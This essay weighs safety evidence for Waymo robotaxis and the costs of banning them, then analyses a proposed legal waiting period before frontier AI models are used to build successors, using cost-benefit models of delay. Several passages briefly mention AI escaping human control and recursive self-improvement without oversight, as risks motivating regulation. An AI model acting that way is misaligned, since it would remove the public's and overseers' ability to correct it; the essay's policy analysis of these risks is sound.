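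About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. Jang studied driverless cars from several companies and estimated that empty vehicles accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag went off have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, even though airbags also go off in empty cars. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the improvement comes from better driving.

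IIHS also has some ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for this kind of research with several people from Waymo, and Waymo's website quotes an IIHS executive under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Nothing suggests that these ties changed the results. A bigger limitation is that every calculation of Waymo's crash rate depends on mileage figures that the company publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing.

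Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that most companies other than Waymo don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says that federal data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and location, which would cost them little because they already record it.

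Waymo's results also don't show that its competitors are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies had reported to California, and found that Waymo's early crash rate in San Francisco was lower than the rate for human drivers, while Cruise's was much higher than the human rate. This is weak evidence because Cruise had driven less than a million miles, but suspending Cruise may not have made the city's roads any less safe.

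### Too few miles to judge deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in the period they studied, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, average drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo drove, with roughly a one in three chance of having none.

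Even over 271 million miles, the same rate gives an expected total of only about six. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but nobody has measured one.

### School buses and closed freeway lanes

A low average crash rate can hide a specific fault that every car in the fleet shares. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo updated its software and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

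On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, but drivers have to stop because children may be crossing, so failing to stop is dangerous even when no one is hit. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

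Later in November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. The DMV said three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and the other over how they responded to people directing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the total at 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries.

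California's ban applies only to freeways, and the published safety figures are no argument against it because they don't cover freeways. Waymo's benchmark is limited to surface streets because the company has driven too little on freeways, and Teoh and colleagues also left freeways out. California let the cars continue on surface streets, where the evidence was strongest. The ban could still do harm if it pushes riders into human-driven cars, but nobody can yet estimate how much.

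### What cities object to

The proposed restriction closest to a ban was in Minneapolis, where Waymo was testing its cars. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ordinance that would require a human "safety monitor" in each robotaxi, paid at least the minimum wage. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), the city council was due to take a final vote on 1 October, and the mayor, who had criticised the measure, could veto it.

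Supporters cited safety and the risk that Uber and Lyft drivers would lose work. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, thought protecting jobs was the larger motive. A robotaxi with a paid person in it costs about as much to run as an ordinary taxi, so the rule could keep the service out without formally banning it.

Drivers' unions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have also campaigned against Waymo, and groups there warned a transportation committee of economic and safety risks, according to *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026). San Diego's council asked for more safeguards in September, after reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Two council members wanted California to restore local control over the cars, according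 to *San Diego City councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (ABC 10 News, 2026).

As San Diego's complaint shows, crash rates measure only one kind of harm. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a patient dies, for example, crash statistics will not include the death.

Minneapolis also has a better safety argument than its critics might expect. Waymo acknowledges that the cities behind its results get no appreciable snow, so those results don't show how its cars would compare with human drivers in a Minnesota winter. Requiring a person in the car for one winter, then dropping the rule if the data were good, would be sensible, but a permanent rule would need a different justification.

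Protecting jobs could be a reason to restrict robotaxis. An elected council is right to care about drivers' incomes, which a safety agency would usually ignore. But it should also count injuries, and say openly when a rule is meant to protect jobs. A fee on each robotaxi ride, paid to drivers who lose work, might help them without keeping safer cars off the road.

The two sides also disagree about how safe a robotaxi has to be. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, complains that people expect robotaxis to be flawless while accepting deaths caused by human drivers. Others think that human drivers are far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". That is a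 good reason to demand further improvement, but a ban would put passengers back in cars driven by average human drivers.

### What a ban in San Francisco would cost

San Francisco has not banned self-driving cars, but there is enough data from the city to estimate the harm a ban would do. Waymo had driven about 16.0 million miles there by the end of 2024 and 82.4 million by June 2026, though the second figure covers the wider Bay Area. The difference is 66.4 million miles in 18 months, or about 44 million a year.

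Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 6.71 for human drivers. If a ban meant that average human drivers drove those miles instead, the city would have 6.04 more injury crashes per million miles, or about 266 more a year. If the true difference were half as large, a ban would still add about 133 a year.

Teoh and colleagues' rates give much lower totals:

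| Source of the rates | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Unprevented per year | If the gain is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.71 | 0.67 | 266 | 133 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.31 | 42 | 21 |

Most of the gap comes from the human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to conditions where its cars drive, but it depends on more adjustments. The choice of benchmark changes the answer about sixfold, far more than halving the safety gain would. A council should therefore ask where the human benchmark came from before arguing over the percentage.

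All four totals assume that an average driver would replace every robotaxi mile. The harm from a ban would be lower if some passengers took the bus, if professional drivers are safer than average, or if empty robotaxis add traffic. It would be higher if the service kept growing. In a city like Minneapolis, where Waymo carries few or no passengers yet, a ban would have little effect in its first year and a larger one each year after.

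### The RAND model and the risk of a backlash

In 2017, before the public could hail a driverless Waymo, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied how delaying self-driving cars would affect road deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In nearly all the scenarios they modelled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Waymo cites their work when people ask why it doesn't wait until its technology is perfect.

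Introducing slightly safer self-driving cars early would save some lives while the public waited for much safer ones, and experience on real roads would help the cars improve sooner.

The main objection is that an early disaster could make the public distrust the industry and delay the better cars. Some invented numbers show when this would matter. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on the trips that robotaxis could take over. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over ten years. After that, much safer cars would save 900 a year, whether the public had started using robotaxis early or waited.

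Now suppose that starting early carries a 25 per cent chance of a disaster that keeps the much safer cars off the road for five years. The expected loss is 0.25 × 5 × 900, or 1,125 lives, so waiting is slightly better. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 450 lives and starting early is clearly better. This assumes that waiting removes the risk of a backlash, which favours waiting, because even much safer cars will have some terrible crashes.

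Some evidence supports the objection. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. One was the Cruise crash. In the other, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. But neither stopped the whole industry. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from about 2.5 million in 2023, the year of the Cruise crash, to 13.5 million in 2024.

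The Cruise crash was also an unusual test of public patience, because a human driver had hit the woman first. If Cruise had told every regulator the next morning that its car had dragged her, the DMV might still have suspended its permit while the company fixed the software, but the agency would have had less reason to doubt everything else Cruise told it.

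## A waiting period before stronger AI models: weighing harm against delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a law that would delay stronger AI models. To weigh such a delay, a government would have to compare benefits that mostly lie in the future with a catastrophe that has never happened. This is harder than estimating the injuries caused by delaying robotaxis, which a city can do because Waymo's cars have already driven hundreds of millions of miles.

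### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access check whether safety practices work as the company describes.
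4. After training a much more capable model, a developer waits "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using it to improve future models.
5. An agency blocks the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could stop a training run inside a company as well as a commercial release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh (2026) thinks this comes close to a licence to train and got less attention than it deserved (*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*).

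The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, where a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people intervening or understanding the result. He doesn't think AI can do this yet but thinks it may be able to soon. The wait restricts only one use of a model, so a hospital could use the new model from the first day if the developer had released it.

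Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next generation of models from November until at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

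He still rejects a general pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would give up great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

### Support, and complaints that the wait is too short

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay within hours, calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, write that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft also spoke in favor of controls that week. But they all agreed on the general direction more than on Amodei's plan. Parekh points out that the OpenAI essay proposes no waiting period and no role for government in enforcing the limits.

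Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who want a longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the first three elements and likes the idea of a wait. He is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might improve. Its model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
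|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, Anthropic's version, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the setback. All the estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a modest rule about how developers use a finished model may slow dangerous capabilities more than a long delay to one training run.

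Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

### Sacks's charge and the commercial winners

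The presidential adviser David Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". As VandeHei and Allen report, he objected that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many companies that adapt small models for business could not. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he complained about a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations, which is roughly a hundredth of what leading models use.

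This is a fair objection to a low cutoff, but a much weaker one to a law that covers only frontier models, where an audit costs very little compared with training. The waiting period is also an unusual barrier to competition because it falls on whoever has just built the strongest model. If a rival that is only catching up did not have to wait, the leader could lose up to three months of its lead. Exempting small models also has a risk, since anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

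Anthropic could still gain from a law, because it already has embedded evaluators and a short wait, and its competitors would have to take on some of the burdens it has accepted voluntarily. This is also the public argument for the law, since a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. Amodei's preference on how to set limits has a commercial side too. He had considered limiting the computing power that developers spend on making models more capable, but now prefers capability thresholds. Parekh notes that a cap on computing would directly hurt demand for Nvidia's chips, while thresholds would not. Licensed testing companies would gain customers under the law.

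Investors' reaction is hard to judge. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh, but had fallen below their offer price the week before. Suspicion of the company's motives predates the plan. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares.

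An earlier draft of Anthropic's legislation leaked in October and drew the opposite complaint. The draft would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

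### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a regulator can make everyone wait for a period of length T before taking the next step in AI. Let Δp be the amount by which waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B the benefits that people lose for each year of delay. The wait is worth it when

Δp × L > B × T.

The left side is the expected harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the loss from waiting. A regulator can repeat this test at the end of each period, and should end the wait when another period would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify the delay.

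Some invented figures show the scale. Suppose the next generation of AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths in the world. A delay of 90 days would then cost about 1.5 million lives. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, the wait has to reduce its probability by

1.5 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.018 percentage points,

or about one chance in 5,500. That is a very small reduction, but 1.5 million deaths is a terrible price if the wait achieves nothing.

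The rule may delay benefits by more or less than the waiting period set in law. A model's direct benefits could arrive on time, since the rule only stops the developer from using the model to build the next one. But waits can add up over several generations of models. If the rule delayed the benefits by the 3.5 to 5 months that Lifland projects for white-collar automation, between 1.75 million and 2.5 million more people would die, on the same assumptions. To offset those deaths, the rule would have to reduce the risk by 0.021 to 0.030 percentage points.

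### The monitor that never stops and the developer that never starts

A single-risk monitor gives the benefits no weight, so B is zero. Any reduction in risk, however small, then justifies another wait. There is nearly always one more test to run, so this monitor almost never has a reason to end the wait.

A developer that counts only its own losses makes the opposite mistake. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, and each 90-day wait costs the company $20 billion in sales and lost advantage. The company would wait only if waiting cut the risk by at least 2 percentage points, more than a hundred times the reduction that would make the wait worthwhile for the public.

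The difference grows when each decision-maker can choose how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 5 per cent and safety work reduces it continuously at a rate of 50 per cent a year, so about 61 per cent of the initial risk remains after one year. Each decision-maker stops waiting when the risk falls to B ÷ (0.5 × L).

| Who decides | Loss in a catastrophe | Loss per year of waiting | Risk at which it stops waiting | Length of wait |
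|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for everyone alive | 8.2 billion lives | 6 million lives | 0.15% | About 7 years |
| Single-risk monitor | 8.2 billion lives | Nothing | 0% | Forever |
| Developer counting only its own losses | $1 trillion | $80 billion | 16% | None |

The seven-year figure depends heavily on how fast safety is assumed to improve. If the risk shrank by only 1 per cent a year, a year of waiting would save about 4 million lives in expectation but lose 6 million, so it would be better not to wait. If the rate were 200 per cent, the best wait would be about two and a half years. A long delay makes sense when safety improves fast enough to justify waiting but too slowly for a short wait to be enough.

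Real developers are not as callous as the one in the table. Their staff would die in a catastrophe too, and Anthropic has just accepted a delay that no law required. But fear for their own lives may not make developers cautious enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even greater risks than would be rational for humanity. That makes sense if they expect AI to make their own lives much longer or richer and care little about people born later.

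Sacks instead thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, without a system of government approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents because it makes them pay for harm to others. But a court cannot take more than a company is worth, and no courts would remain after the worst catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

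### Drug trials and the cost of both errors

Medicine has a more developed method for weighing harm against delay. A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects without helping them, or reject one that does work, which leaves them sick. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first error rarer but the second more common, unless the trial recruits more patients, which takes time.

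The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that has no effect. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether that threshold suits every disease. For 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, they used data on death and disability to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. They then looked for the threshold and trial size with the lowest expected harm.

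For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, around ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer. A regulator that counted only harm from bad drugs would not have noticed that the standard for pancreatic cancer was too strict.

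An AI regulator could copy this by demanding less evidence for a model that mostly helps with neglected diseases than for one that mostly improves advertising. But the comparison with drugs fails for the largest risks. Drug regulators learn from thousands of trials and can withdraw a bad drug. Patients can also refuse to take a drug, but people could not opt out of the effects of a model that escaped control.

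### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep what it has gained.

Another year of AI is worth it while the extra consumption is worth more than the lives put at risk. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should stop when

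v = growth rate ÷ annual risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

Jones starts v at 6, meaning that people value a year of life at six times what they spend in it. As they get richer, extra spending matters less to them and v rises. Under logarithmic utility, one standard assumption in which doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, v rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, but society has run a one in three chance of extinction.

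That gamble looks mad to many people, and small changes to the assumptions remove or shrink it. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should stop once v reaches 5. Because v is already 6, society should never start. If relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer, is 2 instead of 1, the best running time at the original risk drops to about four and a half years and the total risk to about 4 per cent.

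Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that society can tolerate far more AI risk in Jones's model when AI also reduces deaths from other causes. This is because a rich person gains much more from another ten years of life than from a tenth car. The case for accepting serious AI risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

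About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but refusing it is also dangerous.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

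(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If it would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, but the practical choice is usually between launching now and launching later. Even if Bostrom is right that superintelligence could end almost all deaths, a 90-day delay would mean about 15 million more deaths. Under the delay rule, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.19 percentage points.

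Bostrom's fuller model includes this choice. If the initial risk is low, the best strategy is usually to launch as soon as possible. If the risk is higher, it is better to wait, typically for less than ten years, though longer if the risk is very high and safety work is slow. Giving distant years of life less weight than near ones often lengthens the best wait, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it.

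Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Amodei's waiting period is similar in that it begins once a model exists and people can test it, but it delays only research on the next model. A government that wanted Bostrom's pause would also have to use the power to block deployment. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

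Häggström finds the conclusion abhorrent. In *full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as an argument for speeding up AI in circumstances where that would be extremely dangerous. His reading is a little unfair to the paper's model, in which the best choice is sometimes to wait for years, but it is reasonable to worry about how people in a hurry will use the paper.

### People not yet born, guesses and permanent mistakes

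*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. In the forum version, Bostrom says he originally planned to analyse the choice from the viewpoint of reducing existential risk too, but left this for later work. The omission matters because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. If a thousand times as many people could live in the future as live now, and their lives count equally, the reduction in risk needed to justify the 90-day wait falls from 0.018 percentage points to about 0.00002. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on this view if they made survival more likely.

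Many people don't accept that failing to create a life is as bad as ending one. Governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and voters with a sick parent might object if their government gave them more. An agency would do better to publish two results, one that counts future generations and one that doesn't, than to hide the choice in a single number.

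A more practical objection is that nobody can measure the probabilities. No test can detect a change of 0.018 percentage points in the risk of extinction. But the calculation still shows what someone would have to believe to justify the wait. If Paul Christiano's estimate of 4 per cent for the next year is right, and a loss of control would kill everyone, a 90-day wait would only have to remove about half of 1 per cent of that risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent would need the wait to remove about 18 per cent of it, which is a lot to expect from three months of testing.

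Waiting could also increase the risk if a careful developer lost its lead to a careless one, or if American companies lost theirs to Chinese ones, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Δp would then be negative, and even a monitor that ignored every benefit of stronger models should oppose the wait. This is a reason to make the rule cover all the leading developers, and eventually to seek agreements between countries. Lifland doubts that the United States can make the risk very small without such agreements.

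Irreversibility normally favours caution, because a government can end a pointless delay but nobody can reverse extinction. The government may also learn while it waits whether the danger is real, and the simple rule leaves out the value of this information. But deaths during the delay are irreversible too. The delay may also be hard to end, because an agency rarely gets blamed for keeping a restriction. Amodei's outline mentions an agency's discretion to lengthen the waiting period substantially, but not to shorten it. An expiry date that the agency must justify extending would correct some of this bias.

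### Who should do the weighing

Developers know the most about their models, but the table above gives a good reason not to let them decide alone what is safe. Several developers now agree. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Sacks, by contrast, thinks safety is up to the developers, and he described the current fears as becoming "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

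An agency could weigh harm against delay if Congress gave it the right mission. One possible template is the ADVANCE Act's instruction to the nuclear regulator to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. Lifland thinks contested decisions about blocking a model are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather give government that power than rely on companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

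The politics are difficult for now. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any AI law must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for a modest law.

### Advocates on both sides

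A single agency may also be the wrong design. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why organisations often get better information from people who each argue for one side than from a neutral investigator.

Suppose a decision-maker will keep the current policy unless someone finds good evidence for changing it in one direction or the other. The decision-maker can't see how much effort goes into finding evidence, so any reward has to depend on the decision. A neutral investigator who works hard may find strong evidence on both sides, which cancels out and leaves the policy unchanged, just as if the investigator had done nothing. If each search succeeds half the time, a diligent investigator will find both kinds of evidence in a quarter of cases and neither in another quarter, so half the time the decision will be the same as if they hadn't searched.

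Paying investigators for a change of policy does not solve this. An investigator who has found evidence for a delay would have no reason to look for evidence against it, since finding any would cancel the reward. Rewarding one investigator if the case for delay wins and another if the case against it wins gives both a reason to keep looking.

This partly justifies the single-risk monitor and the comparison to a public defender that Persad rejected. A public defender works in a courtroom with a prosecutor and a judge. Similarly, an evaluator can reasonably look only for dangers if somebody equally capable looks for the benefits of release and a third party hears both and decides.

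AI developers are the obvious opponents of delay and have plenty of money to argue their case, but they would mostly defend their revenue, which is a poor measure of what the public would lose by waiting. A company may earn more from automating office work than from a cheap treatment for malaria. Health departments, research funders and patient groups would be better advocates for the public benefits of a new model, if someone paid for the work and gave them access to the models. They could then estimate how many people a 90-day wait would harm.

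Advocates also have an incentive to hide whatever hurts their case. In a trial, each side can usually present what the other leaves out. With AI, the developer owns nearly all the evidence, so evaluators arguing for delay would need legal backing like that of nuclear inspectors.

The third party has to be free to make decisions that neither side likes. A panel whose members serve fixed terms would be the obvious choice, but after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may not be able to protect those members from dismissal. Congress could at least require the panel to publish both sides' estimates and its own reasons each time it extended or ended a wait.
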